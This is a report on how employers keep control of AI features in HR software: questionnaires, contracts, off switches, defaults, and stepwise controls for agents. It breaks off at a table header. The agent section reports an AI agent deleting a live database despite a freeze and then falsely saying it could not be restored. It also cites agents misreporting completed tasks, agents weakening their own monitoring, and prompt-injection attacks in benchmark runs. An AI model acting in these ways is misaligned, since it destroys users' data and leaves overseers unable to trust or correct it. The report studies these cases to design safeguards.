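Most customers send a vendor a questionnaire, or ask for one it has already completed, rather than read its controls one by one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) turns the matrix into questions, 320 by Bregkou's count. It also has a section where vendors justify their answers and give evidence.

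American colleges have their own version, the *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT). Since colleges are also employers, they could use it to assess the HR product. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, produces it with partners. It covers security, privacy and accessibility, and version 4 added questions on AI. Colleges and their vendors can use it for free.

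According to HECVAT Pro's *AI Feature Control and Opt-Out Options*, an unofficial guide to HECVAT version 4.1.0, question AIGN-02 covers whether customers can turn off a product's AI features, either for the whole tenant or for individual users. HECVAT Pro gives the question a weight of five out of ten. It also warns about products whose core functions break when the customer disables AI, and about vendors who build a switch for the tenant but not for individual users.

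According to EDUCAUSE Review's *HECVAT 4* (2025), evaluators can mark items as "non-negotiable", which collects them in a separate tab. A college that marked question AIGN-02 this way could reject the HR product over a missing switch even if the vendor did well on everything else.

Harvey Mudd College in California relies on such switches. Its IT department explains in *AI*, a page of questions and answers, that where possible it turns off anything labelled "AI" until it has reviewed and approved it. If a feature can be turned on for only some people, the department will then do so for faculty or staff who request it.

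The college acknowledges that some features have no switch, such as the Copilot functions built into Windows. Others have a switch that does less than a customer might expect. Administrators can turn off Google's Gemini assistant in Drive and Docs, but a user can still open Gmail and ask Gemini about a spreadsheet. Asked whether it can disable these connections, the college answers "sort of, maybe no". A vendor with a switch like that could honestly answer "yes" to AIGN-02, so a buyer also needs to ask what the feature can still read when it is off.

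Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) gives vendors examples of weak and strong answers. One sample response, about a tool that drafts routine messages, includes the line "a human always reviews them to ensure quality". Purdue labels this response weak and too generic to evaluate. Its strong example names the product and licence, the kind of meeting the software summarises and the system it connects to. For the ranker, a similarly specific answer would identify who reviews the grades, what they see, and whether the software can send a rejection before the review is finished.

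### What goes into the contract

A questionnaire mostly describes the product on the day the vendor filled it in, so a customer who wants to hold the vendor to its promises needs them in the contract. Four contract terms come up repeatedly for AI features.

**Notice of new features.** EDUCAUSE Review's *AI Procurement in Higher Education* (2025), based on survey data and interviews with twelve IT leaders and procurement professionals, warns that vendors might not tell customers when they add AI to a product. Some vendors publish a list of AI features. The education software company Anthology's *List of features with generative AI* (2025) shows the supplier behind each feature and whether the feature is opt-in or opt-out. But Anthology leaves out features in beta or pilot programmes, and cautions that the list may not include all the latest ones. Customers also have to remember to check the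 list, whereas a notice clause requires the vendor to write to them a fixed number of days before a feature arrives.

European customers already have a related right under Article 28 of the GDPR. A vendor that processes personal data for them needs their authorisation to bring in another processor. If that authorisation is general, the vendor must tell them about changes so that they can object. This helps when the vendor hires a new model supplier, but not when it builds a second feature on a supplier the customer has already accepted, so the customer also needs a clause about features.

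**Consent before activation.** Instructure, which makes the Canvas learning platform, states in its *IgniteAI Features Supplement* (2025) that its AI features are "disabled by default and must be enabled by the customer". A buyer should still find out who counts as the customer. In *Concerns and questions* on Instructure's community forum, a user named Debbie asked whether individual teachers or the IT department control the setting that turns the AI on or off. In the HR product, an employer would probably want only its administrator to be able to enable the ranker, without having to enable the records agent too.

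**Limits on training.** Instructure promises not to use "Customer Content" to train or improve its AI features or their underlying models without the customer's prior written consent. A later clause classifies the customer's interactions with the AI, including chat inputs, as "Usage Data", which Instructure may use for any purpose the main agreement permits. Whether the training ban covers a typed question therefore depends on whether the question counts as Customer Content, Usage Data or both, and on which clause prevails if it is both. Employers should check any contract for this ambiguity, because a manager might type "Why does she keep taking sick leave?" into a chat box.

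**Audit rights** let the customer check the vendor's controls, or send somebody to do so. Article 28 of the GDPR again sets a minimum by requiring a processor to supply the information needed to show compliance and to allow audits. This covers the handling of personal data, but not necessarily whether the off switch works. The customer can ask for more, such as the vendor's own test results for the switch and an export of the logs. The vendor may be unable to give access to its model supplier's systems unless it has negotiated audit rights with that supplier, so the CSA's auditors look at the vendor's right to audit the companies that process personal data for it.

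Instructure's supplement contains no audit right and no promise to announce new features. A customer would have to find these in the main agreement or negotiate them. The supplement puts most of the responsibility for oversight on the customer. It says a person should check all output for accuracy before anyone uses it, and it disclaims Instructure's liability for the results. Instructure can suspend the features with or without notice if the law, industry guidelines or its own policies change. Suspension could help if a feature turns out to be harmful, but an employer with the same clause in its HR contract should be able to hire without the tool that ranks candidates.

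### Do buyers enforce more than regulators?

There is a good case that business customers currently do more than regulators to secure human control of AI features. The AI Act's oversight duties and the new rules in Colorado and California don't apply yet, but a buyer can insist on an off switch today and reject a vendor that refuses. Buyers also act before the software assesses any applicants, while regulators usually act after something has gone wrong. HECVAT Pro tells vendors that the ability to disable AI can "make or break enterprise deals". It sells guidance on the HECVAT questionnaire, so it has a reason to exaggerate, but vendors such as Instructure do advertise that their customers are in control.

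That power is unevenly distributed. The people EDUCAUSE Review interviewed thought vendors favoured large and prestigious institutions, and that smaller ones could struggle to get a vendor's attention. Many customers may also not know what to demand. Only 9% of respondents to an EDUCAUSE survey thought their institution's cybersecurity and privacy policies sufficiently addressed the risks of AI. EDUCAUSE Review suggests avoiding contracts of three years or more, which would give a small college a chance to renegotiate sooner.

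Questionnaires also reward vendors for answering well, whether or not their controls work. Wolfia's *What human oversight exists for AI-driven decisions?* (2026) offers a model answer to the oversight question that a vendor's security or sales team can adapt. The page also explains what the buyer is trying to find out, so a conscientious vendor could use it to improve the product, but the buyer can't tell from the answer whether the vendor has done so. A vendor also needs to complete HECVAT only once a year and can send the same file to every college. This saves everyone a lot of work, but a college reading the file in November may get answers from January about a product that has since changed many times.

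A more basic limitation is that the buyer isn't the person being graded. An employer has strong reasons to care about data leaks and features that appear without warning, but weaker reasons to demand that recruiters spend ten minutes on every applicant graded D, because it is paying for the ranker to save that time. Customers will probably press hard for feature switches and limits on AI training, but less hard for careful review of individual applicants, so rejected applicants will mostly have to rely on the law for that review.

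So buyers are probably the stronger enforcers at the moment, but they mainly enforce things they want for themselves and can check. They could check more than they do. Before signing, an employer can ask for a test tenant, turn off the ranker, upload a few invented résumés, and look for grades in the search results, the exports and the chat assistant. If none appear, it can attach the vendor's questionnaire answers to the contract as binding promises, and repeat the test after each major update.

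## How do off switches work, and what is on by default?

From December 2027, the AI Act requires that reviewers be able to stop high-risk features such as the candidate ranker safely, and that the employer suspend the ranker if it may present a risk. The Act doesn't prescribe a tenant-wide off switch, but one would help with both duties.

Ordinary features such as the meeting summariser have no equivalent rule. The AI Act's literacy and transparency duties can apply to them, but a company can meet those duties while leaving the feature on. The GDPR limits these features indirectly, because meeting notes nearly always contain personal data. Article 25 requires the employer, as controller, to ensure that by default the software processes only the personal data necessary for each purpose. Article 28 generally allows the vendor to process that data only on the employer's documented instructions.

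Under Article 25 of the GDPR, an employer that has no use for meeting notes has good grounds for telling the vendor to stop producing them. But the article binds the employer, not the vendor, and the GDPR's preamble says only that software makers should be "encouraged" to design for data protection. The employer therefore mostly has to choose a product that already has an off switch, which is why questionnaires such as HECVAT ask about one.

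### How the software decides whether a feature runs

When someone clicks "Summarise", the invented HR product goes through six checks:

1. Licence: has the employer paid for the feature and assigned this user a licence?
2. Vendor flag: has the vendor released the feature to this tenant? The vendor uses this switch to launch a feature gradually or withdraw it, and customers usually can't see it.
3. Tenant setting: has the administrator turned the feature on or off for everyone, or left the choice to groups?
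4. Group policy: what has the administrator set for the user's department or country?
5. User choice: has the user turned it off for herself?
6. Data rule: may the feature read this particular document?

The software also needs a rule for conflicts. The invented vendor has chosen a strict one, in which any "off" wins:

```
if the user has no licence:                  OFF
if the vendor has not released the feature:  OFF

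setting = the administrator's choice for the tenant
if there is no choice:                       setting = the default
if setting is "disabled":                    OFF
if setting is "let groups decide":
    if any of the user's groups is off:      OFF
    if none of them is on:                   OFF

if the user has turned the feature off:      OFF
remove every document that a data rule excludes
if no documents are left:                    OFF
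otherwise:                                   RUN
```

Suppose Marta, an HR officer in Hamburg, wants the summariser to produce notes from a disciplinary hearing. She has a licence, the vendor has released the summariser to her employer, and the administrator has chosen "let groups decide". The summariser is on for one of her groups, Recruitment, but off for the other, German Staff, because the works council hasn't agreed to it yet. The German Staff setting blocks the summariser at the group check, so Marta gets no notes.

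A month later the works council agrees, and the administrator turns the summariser on for German Staff. Marta's request now passes the group check. She hasn't turned the feature off herself, so the request reaches the data rule. That rule excludes confidential documents and the transcript is labelled "Confidential", so she still gets no notes. An hour later she successfully summarises an ordinary team meeting.

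To Marta, the feature just seems unreliable. A short explanation would help. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, now shows users a message when one of their organisation's data rules has kept it from using some content.

### Other rules for conflicts

Vendors don't all resolve conflicts this way. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where developers store and review code, sells a coding assistant also called Copilot. A large customer, which GitHub calls an enterprise, can contain several organisations, and a developer can have a licence from more than one of them. If those organisations' settings differ, the least restrictive one usually applies, but if the licences come from different enterprises, the most restrictive one almost always does.

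Under GitHub's rule for a single enterprise, Marta would have passed the group check in the first month, because one of her groups allowed the summariser. The data rule would still have blocked it from summarising the disciplinary hearing, but she could have used it for ordinary meetings. GitHub's approach is convenient because joining a second team never removes anyone's access to a tool, but it would have defeated the purpose of the German setting. An employer that turns a feature off for one group for legal reasons needs to know which rule its vendor uses.

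Some settings also force a feature on. In 2025, GitHub changed the "Enabled" setting for GitHub Models, a tool for working with AI models, so that individual projects could no longer turn it off (GitHub, 2025). GitHub said this would suit customers that want to mandate AI tools. To avoid surprises, it moved every enterprise that had used the old "Enabled" setting to "No policy", which leaves the decision to each organisation's administrators.

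An off switch can also fail because it is set at the wrong level. *Settings for AI Trust Layer Policies*, a guide from the automation software vendor UiPath, explains that administrators can set AI policies for a tenant, a group or a single user. However, only the tenant's policy applies to one feature, Context Grounding, so turning it off just for the finance department has no effect.

GitHub has a similar gap. Its customers can let each organisation decide whether to allow a feature, but a separate setting covers people who got their licence directly from the enterprise. The Copilot app and Copilot's command-line tool also have independent policies, so turning off one doesn't turn off the other.

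Changes can also be delayed. UiPath's software keeps a temporary copy of its policies, and a change takes effect only after five minutes. That delay hardly matters for meeting notes, but it could be a long time when an agent is editing pay records, and stopping that agent needs a faster mechanism.

### What "off" can mean

Once the software has decided that a feature is off, it still has to do something about it. It could hide the button, block calls to the model, stop preparing data in the background, or delete what it has already stored. For the HR product's summariser and chat assistant, these differ as follows:

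| What the switch does | What may carry on | How an employer could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hides the button | The software may still write notes that nobody sees | Ask the vendor for a log of the tenant's calls to the model |
| Blocks calls to the model | Indexing may continue, and old notes may stay visible | See whether the calls in that log stop |
| Stops background indexing | The existing index may remain | Add a document while the feature is off, turn it back on, and see whether the assistant finds the document at once |
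| Deletes stored prompts and outputs | Backups and the model supplier's copies may remain | Ask both companies how long they keep copies |

An index is a prepared copy of documents' contents that the assistant can search quickly. The software may build it overnight, before anyone asks a question, so a user can't prevent indexing by not clicking the button.

Generating an AI output and showing it can be separate settings. Okta's *Enable AI* covers software that companies use to review which employees can access which systems. One setting lets the software generate recommendations about access, and a second shows them to reviewers. Turning off only the second would presumably hide the recommendations without stopping the software from generating them.

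When an administrator turns off UiPath's "GenAI activities", which are building blocks for automations, people can still see them and change their settings. The software blocks the call to the model only when an automation runs, so someone could build an automation around a feature that won't work.

Switches that block calls to AI models may not cover everything either. UiPath's master switch for calls to other companies' models doesn't affect its Communications Mining product, which has its own switch. UiPath's controls over individual models also don't apply to models that customers have connected themselves.

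Turning a feature off can also break others. UiPath warns that products and automations that depend on its Context Grounding feature will fail without it. By contrast, when an administrator turns off the AI in UiPath's Healing Agent, which repairs broken automations, the software falls back on an older method that counts how many letters differ between two pieces of text. Employers should ask about such fallbacks before they need to turn a feature off, since recruiters, for example, still need a list of applicants when the AI that ranks them is off.

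Deletion is usually handled separately from turning a feature off. When an administrator turns off Okta's AI summaries, administrators and reviewers can no longer see the summaries from closed reviews, but the summaries may still be stored. By default, UiPath doesn't save prompts and outputs for audit, and customers can't recover them later. It does keep traces, which are records of each step a run took, for 90 days unless the customer chooses one day or seven.

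Some switches combine several of these choices. GitHub (2026) announced in August that it would merge its coding agent with Copilot's chat on the website and in the mobile app, no earlier than 28 September. It would then keep chats for the life of the account instead of 28 days. A customer that opts out loses Copilot on both the website and the mobile app, even if it objects only to the longer storage.

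Separate, clearly labelled controls for using an AI feature and storing its outputs make more sense than a single off switch that also deletes those outputs. An employer that deletes its candidate ranker's outputs as soon as it turns the ranker off may be unable to explain last month's rejections.

### What vendors turn on by default

A feature's default is the state it is in until an administrator changes it. Many administrators never open the settings page, so their tenants keep the default setting.

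Here is what four vendors have chosen:

| Vendor | Default | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UiPath | AI features in its products are on; saving prompts and outputs for audit is off | An administrator, mostly by tenant, group or user |
| Okta | AI summaries and recommendations are on | A "super admin", for the whole organisation |
| Instructure | All its IgniteAI features are off | The customer |
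| GitHub | New models are on, with exceptions; GitHub planned the same for features | Enterprise administrators, who can leave the choice to each organisation |

Okta and Instructure take opposite positions, but their features also differ. Okta's summaries help a reviewer judge whether an employee has unusual access to company systems. Instructure sells software to schools and colleges, where the users include students, and a school might reasonably want to review each feature before it is used.

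Google has gathered many of the AI controls for Workspace, its suite of office software, in an AI control center. There, administrators can see how many people use AI, manage opt-in settings, and control how Workspace and outside AI apps share the organisation's data. The control center also includes older settings that affect AI, such as file labels and rules about trusted domains. Only super administrators can open it, and only in the Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus editions. Companies on cheaper editions have to find whatever AI settings they have elsewhere.

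In July 2026 Microsoft began rolling out simpler controls in Teams that let meeting organisers turn off three AI features, which assist in meetings or summarise them, according to Endicott (2026), in *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap*. It is sensible to let organisers decide, because they know when a meeting is about something sensitive, such as a redundancy, and an administrator may not. But organisers need the right licence to use the controls, and ordinary participants have to ask the organiser.

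### GitHub changes what silence means

The default matters most when a vendor changes it. In November 2025, GitHub's default was still "off" when an enterprise left a Copilot policy unconfigured. GitHub (2025) fixed a fault that month so that such policies were disabled for the enterprise's organisations, to keep features restricted unless its administrators had enabled them or delegated the decision.

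GitHub reversed this for AI models the following summer. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), published on 29 July, gave administrators 28 days to opt out. After that, models they had never configured would follow a new global setting, which was on unless they changed it. GitHub phased in the change between 26 August and 1 September, according to its *Global model policy generally available* (2026). During the rollout, two customers with identical settings could have had different models.

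On 24 September GitHub announced the same approach for Copilot's features. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) quotes GitHub's documentation: "If you don't take action, unconfigured features will be enabled on October 22." Administrators could turn features on, turn them off, or let each organisation decide. GitHub also showed them how many of their policies were still unconfigured.

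The change covered Copilot's automatic code review and its use of MCP servers, which connect an AI assistant to outside tools and data. It had several exceptions:

- GitHub would keep every explicit choice, whether on or off.
- Preview features, which GitHub hasn't fully released, would stay off until a customer opted in.
- A setting that stores a developer's local Copilot sessions in the cloud was outside the change, as were two settings that restrict which models a customer can use for compliance reasons.

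The features may not have turned on that day. Makhana Mornings' *GitHub Copilot's defaults need a deliberate decision* (2026) describes 22 October as the scheduled start of a gradual change, and found that GitHub's documentation still listed the policy as inactive on that date. Another page of the documentation said the policy "will become active soon". Administrators therefore couldn't rely on the announced date and had to check the account to see what their developers could use.

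GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* explains that some models stay off whatever the global setting is. These include models that aren't fully released, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and models outside GitHub's data retention agreement. In November, GitHub (2026) applied this policy to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which requires data retention by default. Administrators of business accounts have to turn the model on themselves.

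In *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, the consultancy Convective objects that "a default that flips on by itself is a change nobody reviewed". It advises customers without a review process for new AI features to choose "Disabled" and turn features on one at a time. It would never leave the MCP setting to a default, because that setting determines what Copilot can reach beyond the code. Convective sells help with such settings, but the advice is sound and costs nothing to follow.

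GitHub seems to have doubts about treating inaction as a choice. In its August notice about models, it said it was considering requiring an explicit decision on the global setting, so that every policy would reflect an intentional choice.

A setting left on "Default" can also change when the vendor changes what the default is. GitHub planned to change the default effort level of Copilot's code reviews from "Lite" to "Balanced" on 28 September. A customer that wanted to keep Lite had to select it by name, because a setting left on "Default" would switch to Balanced. An employer that wants the ranker off should likewise select "Off", even if the default is already off, because an explicit choice is more likely to stay in place if the vendor changes the default.

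### Should features start on or off?

GitHub argues that features should be on by default so that administrators don't have to enable each new model by hand. Users then get improvements without waiting for IT to notice an announcement. This helps because an administrator may be blamed for a harmful feature but get little credit for a useful one, and so has reason to leave features off.

Model retirements strengthen the argument. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* describes GitHub's plan to remove ten models from Copilot between 16 November and 18 December 2026. Replacements generally turn on automatically, but not for customers that have turned off the global setting. If their administrators do nothing, developers lose a model and get no substitute. KBY points out that these are often the companies that reviewed their AI tools most carefully. Even customers that kept the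 global setting on must act to get the suggested replacement for Claude Fable 5, because Fable 5.2 is off by default.

Some AI features are also safeguards. One UiPath feature uses a model to check an agent's work, so turning off all AI by default would remove that check. UiPath says Context Grounding is on by default because customers were already using it. Adding a switch to an existing feature and setting it to off by default could break customers' work.

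The case for having features off by default is that customers may need to prepare before using them. Before an employer uses the ranker, for example, it may need to carry out a data protection impact assessment, tell applicants, train recruiters and consult a works council. Twenty-eight days' notice probably isn't enough time for all of these steps, and the notice may go to an administrator who doesn't know they are necessary.

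Leaving a feature on by mistake is also harder to undo than leaving it off. If a useful feature is off, the employer loses some time and can turn it on tomorrow. If an administrator leaves the ranker on by mistake, the vendor may already have sent hundreds of résumés to its model supplier, and recruiters may have passed over applicants because of the ranker's grades.

For the HR product, this seems a decisive reason to keep the ranker and any agent that can change pay off by default. The case is less clear for the summariser. A vendor could reasonably have it on by default for ordinary meetings if it gives notice and shows participants that it is running, though an employer that discusses health or discipline in meetings would have good reason to object. A vendor shouldn't need a new decision from each customer to fix a fault in a feature they already use, but it should need one to give that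 feature access to a new kind of data.

A vendor can also set no default and require the administrator to choose before the feature becomes available. Some administrators would pick any option just to dismiss the message. But the vendor would at least have a record of who decided and when, and nobody could later claim that the feature had been turned on automatically.

### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised anyway

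A setting can fail even when an administrator has chosen it correctly. Many companies put a "Confidential" label on sensitive emails and use a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to keep Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing them. In early 2026 Copilot Chat summarised such emails anyway. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that the problem was first identified on 21 January. Microsoft had publicly confirmed it by 20 February.

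An error in Microsoft's code caused the exposure, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. It affected emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected. However, a sent reply often contains the message it answers. Microsoft deployed a fix and kept monitoring the problem.

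How long the fault lasted is unclear. WFMD, an American radio station, treats 21 January as the start. But Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, an administrator's first-hand account, gives that as the day customers first reported the problem, so the fault must already have existed. Customers had to notice for themselves that the rule had stopped working, and the administrator hadn't noticed, although the fault affected his own tenant.

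A Microsoft spokesperson told WFMD that Copilot had returned content from emails the user had written and kept in their own folders. This limits the harm considerably, because Copilot didn't show Marta's drafts to her colleagues. The failure still matters because the companies had used the rule to keep certain text away from the AI altogether, whoever was asking. Someone who pastes a Copilot summary into a report may also not realise that part of it came from a confidential draft.

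### Testing the setting

The customers' settings were correct throughout, so a screenshot of the rule, which a company might well have kept as evidence for its compliance programme, would have shown nothing wrong. Only someone who used Copilot and checked what it returned could have seen the fault.

The administrator in the Telkom account says he tested the rule by sending a message about an invented "Project Bunny" with a confidential label, then asking Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot answered that it could find an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because of the label. The rule worked, but the answer still revealed that a message existed. That can be too much in HR, where an employee who asks about "Hamburg redundancies" and learns that there is a confidential document can infer that redundancies are probably being discussed.

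A single test message could easily have missed the fault, because Copilot handled labelled emails in the inbox correctly. A better test for the HR product's chat assistant would cover each place where the software stores text:

1. Put a different made-up phrase in a résumé, an attachment, a draft letter and a meeting transcript, and label all four as confidential.
2. With the data rule off, check that the assistant finds every phrase. If it can't, a blank answer later on proves nothing.
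3. Turn on the rule, wait for the change to take effect, and ask again on the website and in the mobile app, as users from different groups.
4. Record the date, the settings and the answers, and repeat the test after each major update.

The second step is easy to skip. Without it, a test can pass because the software hasn't indexed the document yet, or because somebody misspelled the phrase.

Even a perfect result covers only what the user sees. The software could send the confidential transcript to the model and then remove it from the answer. To rule that out, the employer needs the vendor's log of what went to the model, or at least the vendor's own test results. The vendor can also more easily test often. It could run the same four documents through a test tenant every night and alert its engineers if a phrase appears, so customers don't have to find the fault themselves.

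People also change settings, sometimes for good reasons that they forget to mention. GitHub warns that policies can "drift" if too many people can edit them. It recommends regularly reviewing who has that access and using the audit log to monitor changes. In the HR product, the administrator could get an alert whenever somebody turns on the ranker, and then ask why.

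## How do people keep control of an agent that takes actions?

An agent can do harm before anyone sees a result. Anthropic describes an agent as a model that plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts in a loop. By the time it finishes, it may have changed several records and sent a message. By contrast, someone who checks the meeting summariser's notes can see everything it produced, and a mistake does little harm until a person relies on it.

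### Why checking the result isn't enough

Suppose a manager has agreed that Jonas Weber, who works in the Hamburg warehouse, will switch to four days a week from 1 March. Marta, the HR officer, asks the records agent to make the change. The agent takes five steps:

1. It searches for Jonas Weber's record.
2. It reads his hours, his pay and the employer's rules on part-time work.
3. It cuts his weekly hours from 40 to 32.
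4. It cuts his monthly pay from €4,000 to €3,200.
5. It emails him a confirmation.

But the company employs two people named Jonas Weber, and the agent picks the wrong one, who works in finance. It makes no other mistakes. The new hours follow the rules, the pay matches the hours, and the email accurately describes what the agent did. A reviewer who sees only the email has no reason to object.

An agent's actions can cause harm in combination even if each would be harmless alone. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company, which could leak confidential data. The agent may also take different steps the next time it gets the same task, so a successful test run doesn't show what it will do later.

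Common safeguards don't handle harmful combinations of actions well. Instructions to the model make a bad action less likely but can't prevent it. Permissions can block an action, but they usually don't depend on what the agent did earlier, so an agent that may read salaries and send emails can leak salaries. A content filter might catch a social security number in an email, but it doesn't track which files the agent has just read.

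Kaptein and colleagues propose a check that runs before every action and takes the agent's earlier steps into account. In the HR product, a simple version would block emails to outside addresses for the rest of a task once the agent has opened salary data. Their paper presents no experiments, but a later test of a similar rule, described below, gives the idea some support.

### One task, with a control at each step

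An agent needs its own account. If it used an employee's, the log couldn't show which edits the employee made. Workday creates a separate account for each agent when an administrator configures the agent, according to its *Setup Considerations*, updated in May 2026.

Workday's agents have two permission modes. In "delegate" mode, the agent acts for a person with that person's permissions. In "ambient" mode, it acts as itself with its own permissions, usually on a schedule or after some event. Customers can't change which mode a skill uses. Delegate mode would suit Marta's request, because the agent couldn't open the directors' salaries unless she could. But Marta can probably see and change far more than this task requires, so the invented product allows an action only if both she and the agent have permission for it.

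The employer also limits the agent's tools. The agent can edit hours and pay, but it has no tool for changing bank details or deleting a record. It can change only one employee's record per request, and it can't change anyone's pay by more than 25% in 30 days. The 30-day total matters because a limit on each change is easy to exceed in stages. For example, two 10% rises increase pay by 21%.

The software should enforce these limits outside the language model. If they exist only in the model's instructions, the model may misread them, or someone may hide a contrary instruction in a document it opens. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists using controls outside the model to minimise an agent's privileges among the specific cybersecurity challenges for companies that provide agents.

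Before the agent edits anything, the software shows a preview of the whole change. The preview includes the employee's number and department, the old and new values, the start date and the draft email. Marta can now see that this Jonas works in finance. The software should build the preview from the actual records, because the agent's description might give only the name "Jonas Weber" and repeat the mistake.

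Jonas's manager then approves or rejects the change. One approval for all the edits works better here than a separate request for each, because the manager can see whether the hours and the pay fit together. The approval should cover exactly what the preview showed. If someone edits Jonas's pay while the request is waiting, the software should request a new approval.

If nobody notices the mistake until the agent has changed the hours, stopping the agent then would leave Jonas with 32 hours and full-time pay. The vendor can avoid this by grouping the two edits so that the software saves both or neither. The stop should also cancel any waiting actions and suspend the agent's account, because closing the chat window may not end the task. The stop has to work within seconds, and the agent must not be able to change it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their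 own monitoring.

If both edits have gone through, Marta needs to reverse them. The software has kept the old values, but somebody may have updated Jonas's address since the edits. Restoring his whole record would erase the new address, so the software should restore only the hours and the pay.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file after a later edit had been made. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit, as long as the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. These were small tests with invented files, but the same problem could occur in any record that several people edit.

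### Replit's agent deletes a database

A failure in July 2025 shows why permissions and reversal matter. Replit's AI agent builds software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, founder of the SaaStr community for software businesses, was testing the agent when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

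The freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's access to the database. The German technology site heise online reported that Replit then used the same database for previews, testing and the live product. The app was a demonstration, but the deleted data was real.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what happened. People who investigate such a failure should check the database, the backups and the log. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* cites a study in which agents reported tasks as complete when the systems they were working on showed otherwise.

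Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from live ones. The Stack quotes him saying that this would prevent such a failure "categorically". Replit also improved its system for restoring data and began work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

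According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database. It can read a copy and edit the development database. When the user publishes the app, Replit carries over changes to the database's structure. It flags changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy for testing, and waits for the user's approval.

Blocking the agent from writing to the live database is a much better safeguard than instructing it to freeze changes, because the block still works if the model ignores the instruction. But the agent can still cause a deletion indirectly. It might remove a column from the development database, and a user who approves the update without reading the warning would then remove the live column too. The approval step is useful only if the user understands what the update will delete.

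### Actions that nobody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring exactly the state that existed before an action. Someone must have saved that state in full. Whoever reverses the action must have the authority to write the state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

For the records agent, that rules out exact reversal of several actions:

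- **Disclosing information.** If the agent emails a salary list to the wrong person, deleting the message doesn't make the recipient forget it.
- **Deleting the only copy.** An undo button can't restore data that nobody saved.
- **Causing someone else to act.** An employee who receives a wrong notice about reduced hours may turn down a flat or take a second job before HR corrects it.
- **Missing a moment.** If the agent cancels someone's Friday shift by mistake, she can't go back and work it on Monday.

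*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends explaining the consequences of an undo as well as the command it runs. For example, restoring a file doesn't retract a version that a company has already released. The paper also identifies actions that a company can delay. Holding an email for ten minutes gives a user time to cancel it, although they couldn't take it back once it has been sent.

The employee can also help catch errors. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that people should be able to challenge an agent's action without access to the company's agent console. The confirmation email to Jonas could include a reference number and the name of someone in HR. If he never asked to work part-time, he will probably notice the mistake before anyone else does.

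Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million agent actions and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. But Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these classifications, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where saved versions often make changes easy to undo. An HR agent that writes to employees all day would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions.

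### How much can one reviewer check?

If the records agent proposes 400 changes a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes 3 hours 20 minutes a day, without breaks.

If only the riskiest 5% need approval, the reviewer has 20 changes to check, which takes 10 minutes. The employer could use some of the time saved to check them more carefully. At three minutes each, they would take an hour, and the reviewer could open the employee's record and call the manager if something looked odd.

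To sort actions this way, the vendor first needs a complete list of them. Nannini and colleagues consider it the provider's basic compliance task to inventory the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The vendor and the employer can then ask how much harm each action could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

For reversibility, Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, each with a suggested rule. The examples here are for the invented records agent:

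| Class | Can the employer restore things? | Suggested rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | The agent may act alone | Looking up someone's remaining leave |
| R1, restorable | Yes, exactly | The agent may act, then notify someone | Correcting a job title on an internal record |
| R2, compensable | Nearly, at a limited and known cost | Ask first, or set a budget in advance | Changing pay, where the employer can make up a shortfall |
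| R3, hard to recover | Only with a person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Giving a manager access to another team's records |
| R4, irreversible | No | The agent may never act alone | Emailing salary data outside the company |

Employers need to judge how harmful an action is separately from how easily it can be reversed. An employer can repay a wrongly cut salary next month, but the employee may miss a rent payment first. A birthday message sent to the wrong person can't be taken back but does little harm. A sensible employer would therefore require approval for pay changes, even though they are fairly easy to correct, and might let the agent send birthday messages on its own despite the R4 rule. For actions that are both very harmful and irreversible, the employer could require a second approver or not give the agent the tool.

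### What happens when the sorting is wrong

Underrating the risk of a harmful action is the more serious error, because no reviewer sees the action or can catch the mistake. Overrating the risk of a harmless action only takes up 30 seconds of a reviewer's time.

Suppose four of the 400 daily changes would do serious harm and the sorting sends three of them to the reviewer. One harmful change gets through every day, or about 250 in a working year. The employer could also check 20 random changes a day from the other 380, which would take another 10 minutes. On average, the sample would take 19 working days to catch a harmful change. That is too slow to protect the first employees affected, but without the sample, the employer might not find the fault at all.

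Waghmare and Sufi compared several approval rules by calculating where each would have paused the agent in recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In 29 of the runs, an attacker's planted instructions had led the agent to take a harmful action that the researchers could identify.

| Rule for pausing the agent | Pauses in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 |
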